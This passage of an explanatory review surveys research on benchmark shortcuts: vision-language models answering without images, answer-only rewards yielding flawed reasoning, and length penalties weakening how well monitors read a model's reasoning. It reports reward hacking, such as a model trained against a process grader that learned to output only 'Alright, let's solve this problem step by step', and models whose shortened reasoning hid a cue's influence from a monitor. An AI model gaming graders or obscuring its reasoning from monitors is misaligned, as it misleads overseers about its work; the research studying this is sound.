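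Models also differed from this average. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, the published counts imply that GPT-5.1 kept 71 per cent of its accuracy without the images and Gemini-3-Pro only 47 per cent. Gemini-3-Pro answered 32 per cent of the questions correctly without images and 69 per cent with them. This does not fit the researchers' statement that every model got more of its score from the text than from the images.

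Researchers trained Qwen2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Qwen2.5 was about nine months older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the questions beforehand.

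The result undermines the use of this benchmark to compare machines with doctors, since a system that never looks at an X-ray can outscore radiologists. The small language model had trained on 100,000 questions written in the same way as the test, and could learn which answers tended to go with which wording, while the radiologists had to rely on the X-rays. Its higher score therefore does not mean that it can diagnose chest disease better than a radiologist.

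Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of withholding the image from GPT-5.1. In one, they left it out without saying so. In the other, they said the image had been removed and told the model to make its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when they told the model to guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, 23 had higher scores when the image was left out without notice, and five had lower scores.

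They infer that a model works in a different mode when it assumes an image is present, and can then use clues it does not use when guessing openly. That is possible, but the second prompt also asked the model to write down its reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. Whatever the explanation, designers who look for bad questions by telling a model to guess will probably miss some of them.

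Some of these blind scores may reflect contamination as well as shortcuts. Telling Gemini-3-Pro the benchmark's name raised its accuracy on two tests, which suggests that the model had learned something about them from public data. A blind score combines recall, general knowledge, clues in the wording and luck, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Does a model ignore an image that it has?

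If a model can pass a benchmark without the images, the benchmark does not require looking at them. The model may still use the images when it has them, just as a doctor who can often guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and symptoms may still study the X-ray. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim that models never use images.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested whether RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, used the context in language tests. A version trained on hypotheses alone scored 70 per cent on SNLI, and a version trained on both sentences scored 91. Srikanth and Rudinger then took examples that a model given only part of the input could solve, and made 600 edits to the context that changed the right answer, half in SNLI and half in a related dataset. A model that relied on the hypothesis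 would keep its old answer. The model trained on both sentences got between 75 and 90 per cent right for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and 42 per cent for the other. It had learned to use the context even though its training data often let it answer without it.

This is compatible with the failures on HANS, because a model can use both sentences and still compare them badly. Evidence that a model uses an input therefore does not show that it uses the input as the designers intended.

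The equivalent experiment for images keeps the question and changes the picture. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with eight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They replaced each X-ray with another patient's, chosen so that the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A system that reads X-rays well should keep a correct answer in the first case and change it in the second.

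LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15 per cent of its correct answers when the right answer changed and 14 per cent when it did not, so its changes had little to do with the finding in question. Three other vision-language models clearly used the image, changing 48 to 54 per cent of their correct answers when the right answer changed and 22 to 26 per cent when it did not.

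These three models still kept about half of their answers when the new X-ray contradicted them. They may have done so because they read X-rays poorly, and not only because they ignored them. The researchers also tested a simple classifier that received only the X-ray, so it could not rely on question text, and it changed just under 60 per cent of its correct answers.

The study also shows how combining different kinds of questions into one score can hide the benefit of seeing the image. A text-only medical model scored 55 per cent overall, higher than two of the models that received the X-rays. On one group of questions, for which the right answer was always yes, it scored 92 per cent and beat the models that used the image. On the questions that did require the image, those models did better.

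Models make similar mistakes with ordinary pictures. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object a question asked about with a different one. Six openly available models still answered that the original object was there in 27 to 63 per cent of cases.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) provides evidence on whether training can make a model rely less on the images it is asked about. It compares a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a version that other researchers had trained further on medical images and questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Across 400 questions from four benchmarks, accuracy rose from 56.5 to 58.8 per cent. But when Zafar and colleagues replaced the image with a random one from the same benchmark, the original model changed its answer 48.2 per cent of the time and the further-trained version only 39.8 per cent.

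The change was clearest on PMC-VQA, the benchmark that had supplied the training questions. Accuracy rose by 7 points with the right image, from 50 to 57 per cent, and by 19 points with a random wrong image, from 25 to 44 per cent. Much of what the model had learned was evidently available from the text. Training that rewards correct answers can be expected to produce this pattern when the image adds little to the chance of answering correctly.

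The evidence is limited, however. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, and the overall gain in accuracy amounts to about nine questions. Zafar and colleagues tested one trained version of one model with images, so the result could partly reflect its particular training data. The two measures also disagreed on VQA-RAD. After training, the model changed its answers less often when the image changed, but the right image improved its accuracy more.

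Another approach is to look inside the model. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) ran two openly available models on three benchmarks, with and without the images. They labelled a model's response to a question with its image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if it said without the image that it could not answer. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict these labels from the numbers inside the model as it processes an input.

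To keep the probes from just detecting certain topics, Ben-Levi and colleagues trained some of them on matched pairs. Each pair used the same image and two wordings of the same question, one that had led to a mirage-like response and one that had not. On VQA-RAD, simple probes of the models' main internal state were right 72 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the response was right about 60 per cent of the time. On the other two benchmarks, the probes for the larger model were right less than 58 per cent of the time.

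Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that this gap reflects two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it internally forms something like a false image and answers from that. Nearly all the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirages seemed to require an image, while those from the other benchmarks were more evenly divided, so the researchers think most VQA-RAD mirages are of the second kind. If they are right, removing clues from the text would help only with the first kind.

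They rightly present this as a hypothesis, because a model that analyses an X-ray carefully may still reach the answer it would have guessed without it, and their method would label that answer mirage-like. Their best probes, which were right 96 to 97 per cent of the time on VQA-RAD, used the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image, which is close to the comparison that defined the labels. The probes show that the models' internal states carry information about these labels, but not that the models ignored the image.

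### Removing or rewriting the questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. It first gives every model being compared the questions without their images, then removes each question that at least one model gets right, and finally compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. They applied it to three benchmarks with three models.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
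|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0 → 67.1% | 68.0 → 68.2% | 81.0 → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical) | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5 → 41.1% | 65.9 → 39.1% | 77.8 → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5 → 15.4% | 63.5 → 22.1% | 68.8 → 23.2% |

Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three, but the other two models changed places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM.

The filter discards about three quarters of each benchmark, and many of the discarded questions may have been valid. Suppose every question in a five-option test requires the image, and three models guess independently without it. The chance that at least one guesses a given question right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, so the filter would remove nearly half of these valid questions. With four options it would remove 58 per cent. Using more models would remove still more.

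The remaining questions are also unrepresentative. All three models got them wrong without the image, so they probably include many whose wording suggests a wrong option. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The low scores there do not measure how well the models see in general. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute, or comparing them with the score of a model that took no part in the filtering.

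GPT-5.1 scored 67.1 per cent on the filtered MMMU-Pro, which is some evidence that it uses the images. The filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so a model that always gave the same answer with and without it would score zero. Some answers may have changed by chance between runs, but the score is far too high for a model that did not use the images.

Designers can also fix the questions themselves. To build VSI-Bench-Debiased, researchers used a trained blind model to find and remove suspect questions, which lowered the blind score from 44.7 to 32.0 per cent. This widened the gap between scores with and without vision more than removing the same share of questions at random did. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) uses new questions written directly from 540 images and worded to reveal as little as possible. Without the images, openly available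 models scored 1 to 9 per cent. Writing new questions takes more work, but the result shows that high blind scores are avoidable.

### Training models to decline

Better questions improve the measurement, but they do not change how existing models respond to a missing or mismatched image. Ahmed and colleagues tried to change those responses through training. They argue that models don't learn what to do with a blank or mismatched image because ordinary training data never contain one.

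The method has two stages. The first adjusts the part of the model that passes visual information to the language model, so that a question matches its own image better than other images. The second shows the model each question four times, once each with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another chest X-ray), and a wrong image from a different field. The model learns to answer when it has the right image and to decline in the other three cases. The training set had 3,000 questions from ten fields, including pathology and scanned documents.

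The researchers tested the method on ten models, training some more than once with different random seeds, for 15 trained versions in all. When the image was invalid, the models answered as if it were valid in 45.0 to 88.2 per cent of cases before training and 2.9 to 18.1 per cent afterwards. Another model judged the responses, and a comparison with human labels suggested that it overcounted mirages, so the true rates are probably lower before and after training.

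The improvement depended on the kind of invalid image. Training reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate, averaged over four seeds, from 73.9 to 0.4 per cent on blank images and from 23.7 to 3.5 per cent on images from another field, but only from 37.5 to 24.4 per cent on wrong images from the same field. This last case may matter most in a hospital, where a system could easily receive the wrong patient's scan. To catch the error, the model has to examine what the image shows instead of just recognizing its type.

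The trained models also refused some valid questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 2.6 per cent of them before training and between 3.5 and 25.0 per cent afterwards, across four seeds. The seeds with the fewest mirages had the most refusals of valid questions. One version of InternVL3-8B refused 44.3 per cent of valid questions, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9 to 35.9 per cent. Developers can adjust the balance after training by making the model more or less likely to refuse.

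Simpler remedies also had drawbacks. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when the image did not support the question reduced mirages to 7.0 per cent, but also led it to refuse 38.0 per cent of valid questions. A separate program that blocked mismatched images stopped about as many mirages as one of the trained versions, but left the model with fewer correct answers on valid images, 38 per cent compared with 45.

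In one control experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same questions with only the valid images, as a developer normally would. Its accuracy on valid images rose from 49.0 to 56.2 per cent, but its rate of mirages on invalid images also rose, from 44.7 to 96.4 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen this version, although training had almost entirely removed its useful habit of detecting invalid images. Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages on blank images, but the model still answered more than 90 per cent of the questions that came with a wrong image.

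Training a model to decline questions when the image is missing also doesn't necessarily teach it to make better use of images it is given. On HallusionBench, an outside test of whether answers depend on the image, the fully trained model scored 56.7 per cent and the original 56.2, a difference well within the margin of error.

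## Mathematics and reasoning graded on the final answer

Most mathematics benchmarks grade only the final answer. Designers of an image test can remove the picture and see whether the score falls, but in mathematics the intended step is the model's own reasoning, which is harder to remove.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, give a simple example of an error that grading on the final answer can miss. A model asked for the area of a circle with radius 2 uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π. The area, πr², is also 4π, so the answer earns full marks. With any other radius, the same mistake would have given a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues put 2,500 questions in science, engineering and mathematics to a range of models, and human annotators found that 17 per cent of the responses had a right answer but a flawed derivation.

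A model's reasoning can also be sound but have no effect on the answer, because the answer was already fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. Training can affect whether the reasoning is correct and whether the model uses it in different ways.

### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues define two measures of written reasoning. Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on the reasoning. To calculate it, the researchers cut the reasoning off at each point and make the model answer at once. They record the probability p(k) that it gives, after k tokens (words or pieces of words), to the answer it reached with all T tokens. The score is the average distance between these probabilities and the final one:

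causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p(k), p(T))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Suppose a model gives its final answer a probability of 0.05 near the start of its reasoning and 0.95 at the end. The divergence is about 0.71 bits. If the probability is already 0.90 near the start, the divergence is about 0.007 bits, because the reasoning has hardly changed the probability.

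Reasoning is sufficient if someone else could get the answer from it. To test this, the researchers delete any statement of the answer and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient, because reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 tasks and rewarded only correct answers. Most tasks were puzzles, such as rotating a grid of numbers, decoding a cipher or solving a small sudoku. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests that the model had largely settled on its answers before it began to reason. On a task requiring a series of grid operations, accuracy could improve while the written steps shrank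 to a general plan. A Llama model of similar size, trained on a logic puzzle called futoshiki, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its prompt.

The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that told the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason scored about 5 points lower on average than the one trained to answer directly. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the model trained to reason scored 18 points higher.

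Results from one of the two remedies that Yu and colleagues tested suggest that the low-scoring tasks did need written reasoning. They took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and, before reinforcement learning, trained the model on worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, without the final answers. With 64 solutions, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy levelled off at about 30 per cent without the worked solutions and reached between 50 and 63 per cent with the larger sets.

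Written reasoning could therefore help on these tasks, but the model's own early attempts were probably too poor to score higher than direct answers, so the useful reasoning had to come from another source.

The other remedy needs no worked solutions. Yu and colleagues added a score for either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for a correct answer. Increasing one generally increased the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also measured sufficiency after removing paraphrases of the question, and it still improved.

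However, both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, sufficiency generally improved. The problem seems worst when a small model can learn to answer a puzzle without working through it.

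*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a similar measure to detect reward hacking in mathematics and code when the written reasoning looks plausible but hides how the model got its answer.

### Miracle steps

Neither measure shows whether the reasoning is correct. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions that reach the right answer by unsound reasoning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, and four people then examined its solutions to problems from four benchmarks. They found six kinds of flaw.

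| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing x = 1003 after some confused working, with no justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true of the largest one | 18 |
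| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A solution that divides by x without checking that x is nonzero may need only one more line to fix it, but a miracle step can skip the part that makes the problem hard.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model could already recall some of the answers it jumped to. They asked it for the answer alone and collected its 64 most likely responses. These included the right answer for 83 per cent of the problems where the model's solution had a miracle step, compared with 63 per cent of those where it had other flaws. In AIME, an American competition that supplied some of the problems, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4 per cent of the time.

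The researchers think the model had probably memorized some answers from its training data, though they acknowledge their evidence is only a correlation. Clues in a question could also have narrowed the range of likely answers. Having the right answer among 64 candidates is also much weaker than knowing it.

To discourage flawed solutions, Mang and colleagues replaced the reward for a right answer with a mark out of ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking rubric for each of about 9,000 training problems, with criteria aimed at the six flaws. A rubric might require the solver to check that a formula applies before using it, or to explain how one step leads to the next. A small model, trained to reproduce Gemini's marks, then scored every attempt.

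Mang and colleagues compared a model trained with the rubric reward to one that had the same training except for an answer-only reward. Each model made 1,024 attempts at every problem in the 2024 AIME, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt had both a right answer and sound reasoning. The rubric reward raised the share of solved problems from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent. It also reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50 and neglected conditions from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more complete solutions.

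Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks used to train the scorer and judged the final solutions, so the rubric-trained model may have learned partly to write solutions that Gemini rates highly. People who checked Gemini's judgements found no bias towards that model. But the researchers lacked the resources to test whether Gemini's marks would have worked as well without the rubrics.

### Whether rewarding answers improves reasoning

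The rubric experiment does not establish whether training with an answer-only reward improves or worsens reasoning. Wen and colleagues tested this with a new measure. Their theorem predicts an improvement whenever sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Models trained by reinforcement learning tend to do better than the original model on a single attempt, but the original often catches up when both get hundreds of attempts. Some researchers had concluded that this training only makes existing solutions easier to find. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's late successes were lucky, so they defined CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its chain of thought is also correct. If D out of G recorded attempts qualify, then

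CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Suppose that four of a model's eight attempts reach the right answer, but only one of them by sound reasoning. Pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, or about 79 per cent, while CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 21/28, or 25 per cent.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that another team had trained with answer-only rewards. They used a smaller model to judge the reasoning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained version had a higher CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on two other mathematics tests, where the original model could solve most problems with correct reasoning given enough attempts. The trained version showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems unlike those in the training set.

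They also repeated the training and found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose, but not to 100 per cent. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly on nearly every attempt. For the median such question, only about 70 per cent of the right answers had sound reasoning. Answer-only training could do little to correct the reasoning in the other 30 per cent, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt has the right answer.

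The June 2025 version of the paper describes this kind of training as "uniquely structured to incentivize logical integrity". The version published in 2026 claims only that the training can encourage correct reasoning, and warns that it may reinforce a model's errors when they happen to lead to right answers.

The results of Wen and Yu are mostly compatible. Wen and colleagues measured whether the reasoning was correct, while Yu and colleagues measured whether the model used its reasoning and whether a reader could recover the answer from it. Correct reasoning can still go unused, since a model could write a flawless derivation of an answer it had already chosen. The studies also used very different models and tasks. Wen and colleagues used a model with 32 billion parameters and competition mathematics, while Yu and colleagues used one with 3 billion parameters and mainly puzzles. When Yu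 and colleagues tried hard mathematics problems, their measures improved too.

In *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a Claude model found flawed reasoning in 26 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's right answers before reinforcement learning, and in 8 per cent after training that rewarded only the final answer. The two samples contained different problems, which may account for some of the drop. Together, these studies suggest that answer-only rewards improve reasoning when answers are hard to guess and the model can already reason fairly well, but that some bad reasoning survives because it no longer lowers the reward.

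### Shortcuts in newer models

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for solutions that replaced the reasoning a problem was meant to test with a search, a guess or a remembered formula. A panel of three models voted on each solution, except that no model judged its own.

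The share of credited answers that relied on such shortcuts ranged from 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison. It was 21 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 24 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Counting wrong answers as well, the panel found shortcuts in 2 per cent of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28 per cent of those to competition problems and 37 per cent of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test.

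Experts in each subject labelled 300 solutions, and the panel agreed with their labels about three quarters of the time. It missed 40 shortcuts the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 32 acceptable solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds. The rates may not be lower bounds for models that rarely take shortcuts, because these models produce more acceptable solutions that the panel could wrongly flag.

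The rates also depend on what counts as a shortcut. One problem asked for six consecutive primes that multiply to a given 32-digit number. A model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoided the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves the answer, and the problem did not require any other method its designers may have had in mind.

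Other shortcuts leave the answer unproven. In chemistry, 60 per cent of these shortcuts were guesses. The model typically recalled a plausible compound and checked that it fitted the data, without ruling out alternatives.

Ren and colleagues also told three leading models not to use shortcuts, and allowed them to say they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, and the models declined 22.5 per cent of the problems. The share of problems with both a right answer and an acceptable derivation fell much less, from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. Most of the lost correct answers had therefore come from shortcuts that the models could not replace with proper reasoning. But on competition mathematics, one version of the instructions raised the share of problems with a right answer and an acceptable derivation from 51.9 to 56.2 per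 cent, so the models had sometimes used a shortcut where they could have reasoned properly.

### Grading the steps

An alternative is process grading, which marks each step of a solution. Uesato and colleagues compared it with outcome grading on mathematical word problems in 2022. According to Ye and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues found the following year that a model trained to mark each step was better at choosing among many solutions than one trained to judge only the outcome. The training data was expensive because people had to label every step. Later researchers estimated the labels by having a model complete the solution several times from a given step and counting how often it reached the right answer. This is cheaper, but a step then counts as good if it tends to lead to the right answer, so the method shares some of the weakness of outcome grading.

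Some newer systems grade the whole solution. Ren and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that show why this might help. Experts marked proofs of competition problems and found that models that did well on final answers had written invalid proofs. Wang and colleagues automated the marking by having a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each attempt during training. An attempt earned a reward only if the answer was right and the derivation sound. Compared with rewarding answers alone, this raised Qwen3-14B's average score on seven benchmarks from 43.2 to 47.1 per cent, and its score on the 2024 AIME from 28.9 to 37.1 per cent. But its score on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, fell from 41.3 to 31.6 per cent.

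The grader was useful even though it made many mistakes. In a test on solutions that had right answers but flawed derivations, it caught only 46 per cent, though this was the best result among eight graders. Wang and colleagues had chosen solutions that were hard to judge, so the grader probably did better on ordinary ones.

A model trained against a process grader can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on AIME problems using only a process grader's scores, with no check on the final answer. When the grader was Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. The researchers then had another model reword the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The original model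 had scored 0.25, so about 43 per cent of the gain had come from style.

A second grader, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, looked for wrong steps, and each solution received the score of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the average score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no errors, and the grader did not penalize missing steps. The small model could solve hardly any of the problems, so attempting them would usually have lowered its score.

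A common formula for process rewards carries this risk. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the reward for a step to log q, where q is the grader's estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Since q is at most 1, no step can earn more than zero. With natural logarithms, ten steps with q = 0.95 earn a total of −0.51, while one harmless sentence with q = 0.99 earns −0.01. Unless the reward also depends on the final answer, the model gets the most reward by writing as little as possible.

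Rewarding the final answer as well as the steps does not prevent padding. Ye and colleagues added the average score of the steps to the reward for a right answer, and the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 47.3 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for a model trained on answers alone. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models in other studies learned either to add correct but unnecessary steps or to write very few steps.

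Ye and colleagues had more success when they used the process grader as a filter. They generated extra attempts, discarded those with right answers but poorly rated steps, and trained on the rest with the ordinary reward for answers. Accuracy rose to 51.7 per cent, and the share of right answers with flawed reasoning was 6 per cent instead of 8. A high score for the steps made an attempt more likely to pass the filter but added nothing to its reward, so the model probably had less to gain from padding.

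Even a reliable process grader would not ensure that the model uses the steps it writes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned to write steps that looked sound to the grader but did not affect the final answer.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof fails if any step is missing. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and results already proved. A model that used the circumference formula to find the area of a circle would fail even for a radius of 2, where both formulas give 4π, because it would not have proved anything about the area. A miracle step would also fail unless the model supplied the missing argument. Ren and colleagues list a Lean-verified part of OlymMATH, an olympiad-level benchmark, among designers'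 existing defences against shortcuts.

Formal checking also makes causal importance less of a concern, because the proof is the answer, and it is valid whether or not the model had the idea before writing the proof.

Shortcuts are still possible if the theorem does not match the intended problem. For example, if someone translates a problem into Lean with contradictory conditions, a model could prove the theorem without solving the problem, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which lets authors leave a gap to fill later, so a grader has to reject any proof that contains it.

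A valid proof does not have to use the method that the designers wanted to test. Lean would accept the six primes that the model found by searching, as long as the proof showed that each number was prime, that they were consecutive and that their product was correct. To test a particular technique, designers still have to find problems that nobody can solve without it.

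## Rewards for short reasoning and fast code

Developers often score efficiency directly, by penalizing long reasoning or rewarding fast programs. Training then keeps a step only if it adds more points to the rest of the score than it loses for efficiency, as on the map test with points deducted for long working.

### Three ways to reward short reasoning

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to make them write less. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three reward formulas for this purpose. In all three, "correct" equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

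The first, ThinkPrune, sets a hard limit of L tokens. Training cuts off every attempt at that point, and an attempt earns the reward only if the right answer comes before the cut:

r = correct(first L tokens)

The second, L1, puts a target length b in the prompt and deducts points for every token above or below it. For an attempt of n tokens,

r = correct − α|b − n|

The third, a group length penalty, compares each attempt with the shortest and longest attempts at the same problem:

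r = correct + βλ, where λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min)

If the answer is wrong, λ counts only when it is negative, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus but a long one still loses points.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. The hard limit is 4,000 tokens, the target is 2,000 tokens, α is 0.0002 and β is 0.4.

| Attempt | Hard limit | Target length | Group comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
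| 500 tokens, right, no checking | 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 tokens, right, checked once | 1 | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| 4,500 tokens, right, checked twice | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,500 tokens, wrong | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

The hard limit penalizes only the longest attempt and treats the first two the same. The length target ranks the attempt with one check highest, but only because that attempt is the target length. If the target were 500 tokens, the unchecked attempt would rank highest.

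The group comparison favours the unchecked attempt, although checking can still earn more reward on average if it prevents enough mistakes. If 500-token attempts are right 80 per cent of the time, they earn 0.96 on average, so a 2,000-token attempt has to be right more than 91 per cent of the time to earn more. The pressure to shorten attempts continues however short they become. If all four attempts were between 500 and 510 tokens long, the shortest right answer would still get the full bonus of 0.2.

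### Shorter reasoning as a guide to decisions

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used each formula to train three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They then tested how much the shortened reasoning revealed about the models' decisions on other tasks.

In one test, other models try to predict a trained model's decisions. They see its answer to one case, such as whether a certain patient has diabetes, and predict its answer for a similar patient, first without its reasoning and then with it. If the reasoning raises their accuracy from a₀ to a₁, the score is

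(a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀)

The score is the accuracy gained from reasoning as a share of the largest gain possible. For the original Olmo3-7B, reasoning raised accuracy from 64.2 to 77.9 per cent, a score of 38 per cent. After training with the target-length formula and a target of 1,000 tokens, reasoning raised accuracy only from 65.0 to 72.4 per cent, a score of 21 per cent.

The researchers ran the target-length models at three different targets, for 15 settings in all. The score fell significantly in 11 of them. It fell in one of three models with the hard limit, two of three with the group comparison, and eight of nine settings with the target-length formula. Those nine settings come from only three trained models, so the total of 11 partly reflects how often the researchers tested that one method.

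Some training shortened the reasoning without this loss. On Qwen3-8B, the hard limit cut the reasoning's length by 42 per cent and left the score almost unchanged. The group comparison cut it by 65 per cent, and the score rose from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent.

Where the score fell, it was mainly because the models' answers had become less consistent. No explanation can help a reader predict an answer that varies from one run to the next. The original Olmo3-7B diagnosed diabetes in every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and in almost nobody else. After target-length training with the 1,000-token target, it diagnosed diabetes in 91 per cent of its answers for those patients, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers followed glucose less closely, and the score on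 this task fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent.

Across the 15 settings, changes in score correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and less strongly with changes in length (0.46). The models had trained only on mathematics, so the reward did nothing to preserve their consistency on medical or financial cases.

Inconsistency explains only part of the loss. When a small difference between two cases changed the model's decision, even the original models' reasoning tended to mislead the predictors slightly. Training lowered the predictors' accuracy on such cases by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

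In another test, the researchers added a cue to the question, such as evidence of the user's political views or a false statement that most colleagues favour a certain diagnosis. Another model, the monitor, saw only the reasoning and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. The monitor's score runs from 0 to 1.

No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version on cues about the user's views, even when its reasoning was up to 70 per cent shorter. A model can acknowledge such a cue in one sentence, which fits in a short text.

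The medical cues were harder to detect after heavy compression. Most settings lost 0.1 or less, but with a target of 512 tokens all three models lost more than 0.2. In 40 per cent of the cases where Qwen3-8B gave the answer the cue suggested, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue, compared with 6 per cent before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a diagnosis the model had reached by itself. The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on the final length.

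These models were too small for long agent tasks, so the results do not settle whether monitoring would survive the same training there.

### When the reasoning disappears

Length penalties can eventually remove a model's reasoning. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained with ShorterBetter, a method that treats the length of the shortest correct response in a group as ideal. The model was still shortening its responses after 600 training steps, and it eventually left the reasoning section empty. Accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems, was stable for the first 200 steps and then declined, so a developer who looked only at the early results would have seen shorter responses with no loss of accuracy.

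Wu and colleagues propose an alternative called Step Pruner, which counts paragraphs as a rough measure of reasoning steps. If an attempt has S paragraphs and the shortest right attempt has S*, a right answer earns

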